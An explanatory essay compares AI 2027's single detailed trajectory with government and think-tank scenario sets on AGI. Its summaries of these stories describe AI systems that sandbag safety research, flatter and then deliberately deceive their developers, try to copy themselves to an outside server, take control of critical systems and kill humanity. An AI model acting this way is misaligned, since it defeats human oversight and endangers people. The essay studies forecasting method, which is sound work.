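# One detailed AGI story or several scenarios: two ways of writing about the future of advanced AI

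## Scenarios, forecasts and the two kinds of document

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers who explore what its arrival would bring tend to produce one of two kinds of document. Some write a single trajectory, which is one detailed, dated story of how events unfold, offered as their best guess. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters put online in April 2025. Governments and defence think tanks more often publish a scenario set, which describes several contrasting futures, and they state that none of them is the prediction. A page from each kind of document can look much alike, but only the single trajectory describes what its writers think is most likely to happen.

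Writers set different thresholds for AGI. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column introducing *AI 2027*, called AGI "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company announces that it has reached AGI in July 2027, when it releases a model that outperforms the company's typical employee. Superintelligence arrives five months later. AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, defines superintelligence in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

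A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date and often with a probability, such as "There is a 30% chance that AI will write all of a software company's code by the end of 2028." It doesn't have to describe how the event would come about. A scenario describes one way events could run, with enough causes and consequences that a reader can follow how one thing leads to the next. A fire drill starts from a scenario, but the people running it aren't forecasting a fire. A scenario is also a forecast only if its writers claim that it will happen or say how likely it is.

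### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows AI development from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. *AI 2027* is the sequel to his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which later won him a reputation for foresight. He had meant to continue that post to AGI but "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction that the user Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

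His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises policymakers; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger who volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style. Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. He explained that plenty of people said some sort of AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone was working through what it would look like. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

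The story opens in 2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, which are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain, an American company invented to avoid singling out a real firm, is building the world's largest datacentres and concentrating on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 it is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with its model Agent-1 than it would without it. In mid-2026 China, short of chips, starts to pull its AI companies into one national effort, and late that year a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the market for junior programmers into turmoil. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and in February Chinese spies steal its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Algorithmic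 progress reaches ten times its normal speed by June and about fifty times in September, with Agent-4, so that a year's worth takes a week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it holds back on safety research that might expose it. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the White House sets up a joint committee of company and government officials to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

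The reader then chooses an ending. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's purposes, and officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. During 2028, AI-run factories build enormous numbers of robots. In 2030, once the machines can manage without people, they kill humanity with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, according to the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to a small committee of company leaders and officials, who now hold power over everyone else and happen to use it mostly well.

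The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* accompanies its story with numerical forecasts. In the online edition, a panel beside the text updates its figures as the reader scrolls. For late 2026 it gives OpenBrain annual revenue of $35 billion and a power requirement of 6 gigawatts, with AI using 2.5% of American power capacity. The footnotes contain more numbers, some precise enough to check. One forecast was that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert typically scores about 70%. Expandable boxes give the authors' reasoning, and in two of these they warn that their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026 and again where the story forks.

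Then there are the five forecasting appendices, which the authors collected on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page:

- The compute forecast covers chip production and the computing power available to run AI. It supports the claim that by 2027 companies will train models with 1,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and will use hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants.
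- In the timelines forecast the authors estimate when a "superhuman coder" will appear, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only faster and more cheaply. They start from measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete.
- The takeoff forecast runs from that coder to superintelligence. For each step between two milestones the authors first guess how long human researchers would need on their own, and then shorten the guess by however much AI would be speeding up research at that stage. They arrive at roughly a year in total.
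- The AI goals forecast surveys what advanced systems might end up wanting, and the security forecast deals with the theft of models and research secrets.

These appendices shaped the story to different degrees. Lifland said that the compute numbers went more or less straight into it, and that the team picked Agent-4's goals from the hypotheses they had listed for the goals forecast. The timelines and takeoff work came late, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those two appendices therefore mainly explain the team's reasoning, and the year in the title did not come from a model. Alexander still thinks the appendices matter a lot. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he complained that many readers had missed them, though he thinks they make the scenario more than a "cool story". The team's newer model puts the full automation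 of coding about three to five years later than the old one did.

### Scenario sets

The practice of writing several futures at once comes from American defence planning. Its central figure is Herman Kahn, a mathematician who, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Kahn, Herman*, worked from 1947 to 1959 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US military. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962), he discussed a nuclear war that one side might win, which many people found cold-blooded. Mechanical Dolphin's blog post *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also did work for RAND, with the term "scenario". In Hollywood the word meant an outline for a proposed film, and Rosten applied it to his colleagues' projections of the future.

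In RAND's 2012 review of its own work on uncertainty, Paul K. Davis describes how its planners gradually lost faith in working from any single scenario. They first concentrated on one standard case, then moved to a longer list of named cases, such as a war with North Korea, and later saw that each named case could vary endlessly in warning time, the size of forces, the behaviour of allies and other respects. Davis treats a scenario as a complete set of assumptions, or one point in a space with many dimensions, and thinks analysts should explore as much of that space as possible. He would often give no special credence to a baseline case, because other cases, some of them drastically different, are just as likely. He is writing about deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows with confidence what model fits the problem, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes.

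He adds that people would have called the fall of the shah of Iran, the break-up of the Soviet Union, the invasion of Kuwait and the attacks of September 11 each unlikely in advance. But at least one event on a long list of such shocks is very likely to happen, and planners cannot tell which.

Companies began adopting the method in the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook 2017) reconstructs this change from archives. The most famous example is the oil company Shell. Harvard Business Review (2013) dates Shell's first oil-price scenarios to 1971 at the latest. Around then the company brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning at its French arm, to win the attention of senior executives. He did so by telling plausible stories about how the world around the business might develop. The oil crisis came in 1973. Shell (2013) says its decision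 makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it", though this is the company's own praise of its planners, forty years later. The Harvard Business Review article makes a weaker claim, that the planners had envisioned the turmoil "to some extent".

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, based his case for scenarios mainly on the failings of forecasts. He argued that planning by forecast had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that since the early 1970s the errors had become more frequent and occasionally enormous. Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, repeat his best-known observation, that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most.

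Several public bodies and think tanks now write sets of scenarios about AI. The British Government Office for Science has one for AI in 2030. RAND has one on how AGI might change the balance of power between nations. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has one on the paths advanced AI could take.

### Why two endings do not make a set

The scenarios in a set are supposed to differ over the large things that planners cannot foresee. The two endings of *AI 2027* can look like such a set, but they diverge over one committee's vote. They share everything up to October 2027, including the speed of progress, the Chinese theft and the misaligned Agent-4, and both go on to superintelligence soon afterwards. Neither covers a stall in AI progress or the arrival of AGI in 2045.

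The AI Futures Project considers the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending. The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same fork and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. In a note on the site, they say this ending was harder to write because they were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult position. Lifland said they included a second ending partly because readers might otherwise have thought the team more confident than it was. The team also offered prizes for rival scenarios, and David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts, wrote an alternative branch, according to the acknowledgements. A collection of such stories by different people would begin to resemble a set of scenarios, though nobody would have chosen them for their contrast.

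The stated aim distinguishes a forecast from a scenario. "AI 2027" states that "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and its writers chose 2027 because it was their modal (most likely) year, even though their median dates, with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later. The 2013 article on Shell describes the opposite attitude, saying that scenario planning there "has never really been about predicting the future".

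### Four points of comparison

The main points of comparison are detail, persuasion, probabilities and later checking. Each event an author adds to a story is one more thing that has to come true, but working out the events can also reveal connections that a vaguer account would miss. Lifland said that readers find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. This helps an author who wants attention, but it may mislead a reader who is trying to judge how likely the events are.

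The two camps differ more openly over probabilities. Forecasters routinely give them, while people who write scenario sets often decline to, and it is not obvious what a probability attached to a whole story would refer to. AI 2027 makes concrete predictions in the hope that people can "evaluate years later who was right". It is harder to see what would count as a mistake in a set of scenarios that makes no predictions.

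## What a single detailed trajectory claims

The team behind *AI 2027* describes it in several ways that don't quite agree. The AI Futures Project's website calls the scenario a "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures", and its footnote to the original edition says the scenario depicts "something like our mode". The preface to the PDF edition claims only that the authors thought the finished story was plausible.

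"Best guess" could mean at least four things:

- The modal path is the most likely course of events. Any other course, described in the same detail, is less likely. The modal path can still be very unlikely itself.
- A path with the median date puts the main event at the point where half the probability lies earlier and half later.
- A typical sample is the kind of future someone would get by drawing one at random from all the possible futures, with likelier futures coming up more often. It contains about as many surprises as real history does.
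- An illustration of a mechanism shows how one development could lead to another. The dates and names could all be wrong and the illustration would still be useful, as long as the causes work as described.

Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team hadn't worked out in much detail which of these it intended. He said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. The four readings fit different parts of *AI 2027*, and some parts fit none of them well.

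### The year in the title

A forecaster's most likely year and median year can be far apart. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years and the possibility that it never comes. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median year is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. She can consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of 2027.

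Forecasts of AGI tend to be lopsided in this way, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades. Lifland adds that AI companies have been multiplying their computing power and research staff at a pace they can't sustain into the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress slows, and the remaining probability stretches over a long period.

The authors' own forecasts fit this pattern. In a statement reproduced in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said that his median for AGI had been 2027 since 2022 and had now moved to 2028. He mainly credited an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about how long it would take to get from AI that does well on benchmarks to AI that can do the real work. Lifland's median was around 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the superhuman coder,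 which arrives in March 2027 in the story.

Alexander announced the project in *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the other team members, himself included, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. When *AI 2027* came out, none of its authors had a median of 2027. They kept the year because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely and because, Alexander admitted, it would be "annoying to change". Lifland said everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

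Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move faster than this in only about one future in five. 2027 can still be the most likely single year, as it is in the invented forecast above, where only 21% of the probability falls in or before it. But a government that hears "most likely" may prepare for 2027 and little else, whereas it will also prepare for a much longer wait if it hears that the story is faster than four futures in five.

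The AI Futures Project started the story's takeoff in the year it considered most likely, but set the pace at roughly its median guess. During 2027 the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at every task. The project says the real pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

It is reasonable for a story to combine early automation of coding with a fast takeoff, because the two depend on each other. Lifland explained that if companies fully automate coding soon, this is evidence that it didn't take much computing power or many new algorithms, so the remaining steps to superintelligence probably won't take much either. A story in which AI automates coding in 2027 should have a faster takeoff than one in which this happens in 2040. The team's published takeoff speed estimates accordingly assume a superhuman coder in March 2027.

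A single story can't always use the median for every date and for every gap between dates. In Lifland's newer forecasts, his median for the full automation of coding is about 2032 and his median for AI that beats top human experts at basically everything is about 2035, but his median for the time between the two is only about 1.25 years. Medians of lopsided distributions don't add up the way averages do, and each of these distributions has a long tail of slow futures. A story that put both milestones at their median dates would have a gap more than twice as long as his median gap, and shortening the gap to the median would mean moving at least one of the milestones.

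### Why the likeliest story is too smooth

Lifland described a problem for any writer who builds a story by asking what is most likely to happen in each successive period. Suppose some wild event, such as a war that cuts off the supply of AI chips, has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. Each month, the most likely outcome is that it doesn't happen, so the writer leaves it out every time.

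From April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, to December 2027, when its superintelligence arrives, there are 33 months. If the months are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without the event is

$$0.97^{33} \approx 0.37.$$

The chance of at least one war is therefore about 63%. Although the writer made the best choice all 33 times, the story is probably wrong about whether there is a war.

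The uneventful story is still the most likely one if the future is described month by month. A future in which the war breaks out in June 2026 and no other such event occurs has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97³², or about 1.1%, compared with 36.6% for the future with no war. But a single war could break out in any of 33 months, and together the futures with exactly one war have a probability of about 37.4%. One is therefore the most likely number of wars, even though the most likely month-by-month history has none. Lifland made the same point more loosely when he said that what counts as the most likely thing depends on the level of abstraction.

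The real world has more than one kind of wild event. If there were five independent kinds, each with a 3% chance of happening in a given month, a typical 33-month period would contain about five wild events, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. A story with no wild events would still follow the most likely outcome in each month, but it would resemble almost none of the futures that could happen.

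Lifland partly agrees with the criticism that *AI 2027* runs too smoothly. He said that the team knew about the problem and tried to avoid a story that was "too normal", but that it probably didn't go far enough and perhaps should have sampled more crazy events. He also recognized that any particular wild event is very unlikely, so each one would have given critics something to ridicule.

*AI 2027* includes shocks, such as the theft of Agent-2 and the leak to the *New York Times*, but both follow from its main plot, in which two countries race and a company hides its safety problems. Military conflict doesn't get past planning before the story forks in October 2027. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan in mid-2026, and their hawks urge action again in August 2027. That same month, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. It is probably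 right to leave out any one of these actions, but leaving out all of them is a stronger claim.

To write a typical sample, the authors could have listed the surprising events they thought possible in each month, drawn random numbers to decide which ones happened, and written down the consequences, even those that were awkward for the plot. They would also have drawn the date of AGI at random, and Lifland, with a median of 2031, would have drawn a later year about half the time. The result would be more like real history than *AI 2027* is, but also much more arbitrary, since a second set of draws could produce a different war or none. A reader would need several such stories to get any sense of the range.

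### What the team tried to get right

Lifland distinguished the high-level claims from the details. The team tried to describe what it thought was most likely for the timing of AGI, the misalignment of the AIs and the involvement of the government. It had to fill in the rest, often knowing that a particular choice was improbable.

His example was the AIs' goals. In the story, they come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, influence and not being shut down. The team generally chose the hypothesis it considered most likely. Lifland couldn't remember exactly what probability they had given this one, but thought it was maybe 10% or 20%, which would mean the team considered it probably wrong. He said any specific answer would have been unlikely.

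The team was even less committed to other details. In the story, OpenBrain's researchers try particular safety techniques in particular months. Lifland considers these an "existence proof" of something that could plausibly happen, but he isn't at all confident that companies will use those techniques. The team also had no strong feelings about why the AIs wait until 2030 to take over, even though they already have the situation under control at the end of 2027.

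Lifland put the chance that misaligned AIs would kill all humans, as they do with a bioweapon in the story, at under 50%, though many readers would take this for the main prediction. He said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks such AIs would give up very little by keeping people alive, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough for them to do it. The authors did think that once misaligned AIs ran everything, people would have lost control for good.

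Even the high-level claims don't all rest on the same kind of support. Lifland said the team's decision to make the AIs misaligned probably just reflected the median view its members had held going in. They used a whiteboard to work out what the AIs would want at each stage and why. At first the AIs are too weak for their goals to matter much. Then they learn to flatter, because training rewards answers that sound good, and later they develop drives that the company notices and fails to train out. Finally they deceive people deliberately. This gave the team a coherent account of how misalignment could develop, but not a probability that it would. Lifland said he is generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well.

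The details are also hard to separate from the main claims, because the rest of the story depends on some of them. In March 2027 OpenBrain has its AIs reason in long lists of numbers, which people can't read, instead of in English, and this is one of the main reasons why things go badly. The authors guess that the change will be worthwhile by about then, but they concede in an accompanying box that the AIs that first automate AI research might still be reasoning mostly in honest English. In that case humans would find misalignment much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

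### How much came from the numbers

The AI Futures Project compares its work to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which are worth running even if nobody can predict the war. This comparison seems to fit the fourth reading, in which the story illustrates a mechanism. The mechanism in *AI 2027* is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

Lifland illustrated the team's takeoff calculation with the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, using figures he recalled only roughly. If humans without AI would need three years and the superhuman coder makes research go five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. In the story it takes five months, from March to August 2027. Lifland said the takeoff forecast influenced how the team spaced these milestones, but nobody worked out the dates first and copied them into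 the story.

The mechanism doesn't determine when all this begins. In their original timelines forecast, the team extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, which had recently been doubling about every four months. They gave a 45% chance that this length would keep doubling at a steady rate, a 45% chance that each doubling would come faster than the last, and a 10% chance that growth would slow. For accelerating growth, they assumed that each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, a figure Lifland described as crude.

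Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the trend reaches infinity. If each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, the total is 80 months. Changing one guessed number by five percentage points therefore moves the end of the trend by more than three years. This calculation leaves out everything else in the team's model, but it shows how sensitive the date is to that guess.

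Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data, get a date of 2045 instead of 2027 and be just as justified. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend they could agree on how to extend. A reader can therefore believe everything in *AI 2027* about how AI would speed up AI research and still think the date is off by decades.

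The year in the title reflects Kokotajlo's views when the team started writing in early 2024. He thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that looked likely to last beyond 2027 before AI reached the top score. METR's measurements of task length came out later. After working on the timelines forecast, Lifland moved his median for AGI from the mid-2030s to about 2031, but the story's dates didn't change. A chart in the online edition showing AI's coding abilities growing towards 2027 wasn't a proper output of the forecast either. In December 2025 the team reported a mistake in how it had generated the curve and added an actual trajectory from its model.

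The scenario also has a single leading company, OpenBrain. Lifland recalled that OpenAI had probably been ahead in early 2024, so the team assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but the team left OpenBrain alone in front because, Lifland said, a big change would have affected the whole scenario. He thinks that if several companies had been evenly matched, the public would probably have seen new AIs sooner after they were built, and power would have been somewhat less likely to end up in one place, although distrust between the companies could have made the race more reckless.

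In some important respects, the story that the team published as its best guess in April 2025 was its best guess from the year before. Long, detailed scenarios are likely to have this problem because they take so much work to revise.

### What the two endings claim

Filan also asked why a forecast should have two endings when the authors thought one of them more likely. Lifland gave several reasons besides the worry about seeming too confident. The team wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. Writing the second ending was also useful to the authors, partly because they tried to write a safer version and couldn't make it realistic. They also hoped two endings would appeal to a wider range of readers.

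The race ending continues the path the authors think is most likely, while the slowdown ending describes how they think humans would most likely stay in control if they did. The slowdown ending can therefore be the most likely of the good outcomes without being likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 futures beginning at the fork turn out well. If 6 of those 30 go roughly like the slowdown ending and no other good course is as common, then the authors have found the most likely way to succeed, even though it happens in only 6 futures out of 100.

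Lifland agreed with Filan that the slowdown ending requires more luck than humanity should expect. The companies and officials have only a few months to spare and can't properly test whether their new AI is aligned, but it turns out to be. Filan described this ending as mostly a forecast of what governments would do and, to some degree, "wishcasting" about alignment, and Lifland thought that was a good description.

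Neither ending is a plan. The authors say that slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they reject many of the other choices that people make in both branches. They also deny mixing prediction with recommendation to make the prediction come true, and say they hope that what they depict doesn't happen. The slowdown ending isn't evidence that a pause of a few months is enough to make AI safe, because the authors set out to describe a future in which the pause worked.

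## How a set of scenarios is built and what it is for

*AI 2027* was written by asking, one period at a time, what would happen next. People who build a set of scenarios usually start instead by looking for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important and hard to predict. They then write futures that differ on those factors. Something important but easy to predict, such as the number of sixty-year-olds in a country five years from now, can stay the same in every scenario.

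### The British scenarios for 2030

The British government has produced two editions of a set of scenarios about AI in 2030. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the office made the first edition in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts and published it in April 2025. It began by choosing five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would deal with one another over it. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

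Some combinations contradict themselves. The office looked for these by comparing each outcome with every other, partly through morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables can occur together. If two outcomes are incompatible, every combination that contains both is ruled out. The other three of the five factors can still vary, so each incompatible pair rules out 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations. The office's tests left 13. Four incompatible pairs can rule out the other 19 if they overlap in the right way, so a few judgements about which outcomes are compatible can remove more than half of the possible futures.

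The experts then voted for the five of the 32 combinations that they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each. They weren't voting on which futures were most likely, and the five may leave out a lot.

In June 2026 the office published a new edition, which it had prepared with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the science ministry. It kept the old uncertainties with small changes, but it separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different matter from what AI does to their jobs. There are now six uncertainties, each with a low end and a high end:

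- Capability runs from AI that struggles with long, open-ended tasks to AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities.
- Distribution and model access runs from a few companies and countries monopolising the leading systems to many competitors offering systems that everyone can afford.
- Security runs from AI that often evades human control, with severe and widespread misuse, to AI that acts as intended.
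- Adoption runs from regular use for certain tasks to AI that people have built into the whole economy and trust to act by itself.
- Labour displacement runs from AI that mainly helps workers to AI that mainly replaces them.
- Global cooperation runs from rivalry that leads to conflict to shared standards among countries that still compete.

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Scores of 1 and 5 mark the limits of what it finds plausible for 2030, and even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The five scenarios fall into three groups by how capable AI becomes.

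| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit what AI may do, the economy gains little, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which spreads both the benefits and the misuse |
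| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear, and allies agree on safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI is generally safe but replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The United States and China race, and AIs with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

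Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 for distribution and 2 for security. An official can compare them to see what might change if progress slows but powerful models become freely available.

Much of Take-Off resembles *AI 2027*, although AI overtakes human experts from 2029 instead of 2027. AI automates AI research, the leading American companies partner with their government, and China is close behind. A leaked memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people under pressure to win the race dismiss the concerns. British officials receive this story with four others that contradict it, including two in which progress slows down.

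The office says its scenarios are not predictions, and it does not estimate how likely they are. It also says they aren't mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each or move from one to another. AI progress can't both slow down and take off by 2030, but it could slow down first and then unexpectedly speed up, a possibility the office raises in its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn.

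The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do. Officials use them to test policies, and a scenario that already included a new British law on AI and jobs couldn't show what difference the law would make. The office therefore thinks the mass unemployment in Take-Off could happen if Britain did nothing about it, although the government would certainly react.

Even after these precautions, the set still rests on some assumptions about how the world works. The office generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. It concedes that this could be wrong, for example if laws or habits inside organisations hold adoption back, and that job losses might then be smaller too. None of the five scenarios combines the highest capability with low adoption, so a department that wanted to test its plans against that combination would have to write the scenario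 itself.

The office recommends three exercises. In stress testing, officials test one policy against all five scenarios and note where it fails, whom it hurts and what they would have to change. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards from 2030 to the steps that would lead there. They can also introduce a sudden shock and see whether it disrupts a policy or pushes events from one scenario towards another. The scenarios are deliberately broad, and the office expects each department to add details for its own field.

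### How other groups chose their futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND in July 2025, builds eight scenarios from two questions. The first is whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The second is who gains power as a result. The report allows four answers to the second question: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or development halts before anyone has AGI. It includes a scenario for every combination of answers. In "The New '90s", for instance, one actor leads and the United States gains, while in "Cold War 2" several actors race and America's adversaries gain.

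They drafted the scenarios after reviewing the literature, then revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They selected futures for their impact, including some they considered unlikely, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

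Pavel and colleagues say they designed the scenarios to show that centralisation is crucial to who gains power. The grid can't show this, because each of the four outcomes appears once under centralised development and once under decentralised development. Support for the claim comes instead from the interviews, in which experts regularly named centralisation as important, and from the team's own arguments about particular cases. They argue, for example, that cheaper training would let more groups build powerful AI, which would make it harder for any one country to dominate.

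The paper also assumes from the start that AGI is possible and will transform the world. In its two scenarios without AGI, development is halted, in one case by war. None of its scenarios is like Slow Burn, in which the technology itself proves harder to improve. The paper acknowledges that most of the people interviewed were AI experts, and that the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots.

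The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) has five main scenarios with two endings each. The Centre started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine, choosing those that mattered for decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact threshold. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development.

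Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The centre looked at pairs and triples of answers and removed combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as so urgent. It grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives and revised them with help from about 20 experts.

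The centre left job losses out of its nine factors because they depend largely on how well AI can work by itself, whereas the British office made labour displacement a separate factor in 2026. Both choices are reasonable because the critical uncertainties depend on the decisions that the scenarios are meant to inform. A British employment official needs to know what happens if capable AI doesn't displace many workers, while somebody negotiating an AI treaty may care much more about whether the United States has a narrow lead over China.

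The centre wrote its scenarios as dated stories, so they read much like *AI 2027*. In the Plateau scenario, AI companies begin to run out of good training data, investors lose enthusiasm, and by 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run five times larger than any public one so far. In the ending "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people gradually find good uses for the technology they already have. In "Decentralised mayhem", the larger run succeeds, and a rival then releases a similar model that anyone can download. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

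The story in *AI 2027* branches on a committee's decision, whereas Plateau branches on whether a technique works, which nobody in the story can decide. Some of the centre's scenarios also share their first years, until a distinctive event separates them.

The people who make the two kinds of document have worked together. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised the centre, which had also studied Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". The centre used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* as a guide to how large training runs could become. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 3.5 a year in the centre's Take-off scenario and 2.5 a year in Plateau, and growth slows over time in both. The centre chose these figures to match the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but aren't independent evidence for them.

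*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 that discussed Canada's set of scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry took part, and the organisers sent them a background paper describing the scenarios beforehand. The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They chose five scenarios that would draw attention to risks that governments were neglecting. In the slowest, AI in 2030 is barely better than it was at the start, which is less progress than in any of the British scenarios. At the other extreme, one or more superintelligent AIs are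 beyond anyone's control. The other three are a world of widely used AI short of AGI, a contest between several controllable superintelligences, and a world in which a single actor controls the only superintelligence.

The Canadian organisers arrived at a useful range of scenarios without a grid of hundreds of combinations. Building a grid makes people consider combinations that hadn't occurred to them, but they still have to choose among those that remain after others are ruled out. The British office made this choice by vote, and the Centre for Future Generations made it through discussion among its staff.

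### Assumption-based planning

Scenarios are most useful to planners who already have a plan to test. One way to test it is assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and three colleagues set out at RAND in 1993. Planners list the plan's assumptions, identify those that could fail and make the plan fail too, and choose signposts (events that would warn them that an assumption is failing). They can then try to keep those assumptions true and prepare in case they fail.

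Suppose an American official plans to keep the country ahead in AI by denying its rivals the most advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues examine a future of this kind, in which several countries develop AGI but the United States and its allies do best out of it. They list several assumptions behind it:

- The United States keeps its lead in research and talent.
- Businesses adopt AGI quickly enough to pay for further investment.
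- Being first brings a lasting advantage, and a rival can't do almost as well by copying a little later.
- Allied countries help to restrict chips, since the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain.
- Developers can make AGI reliable and keep it under control.

The official might think that allied help is essential but fragile, because chip companies in other countries lose money when their governments restrict exports. A good signpost would be an allied government approving a kind of sale it had previously refused. The official could try to keep the allies' help by compensating them for their losses, and could prepare for rivals getting the chips anyway, for example by strengthening the country's defences against cyberattacks. These steps are worth taking only if the official thinks the allies are likely enough to give up, but they don't require an exact probability.

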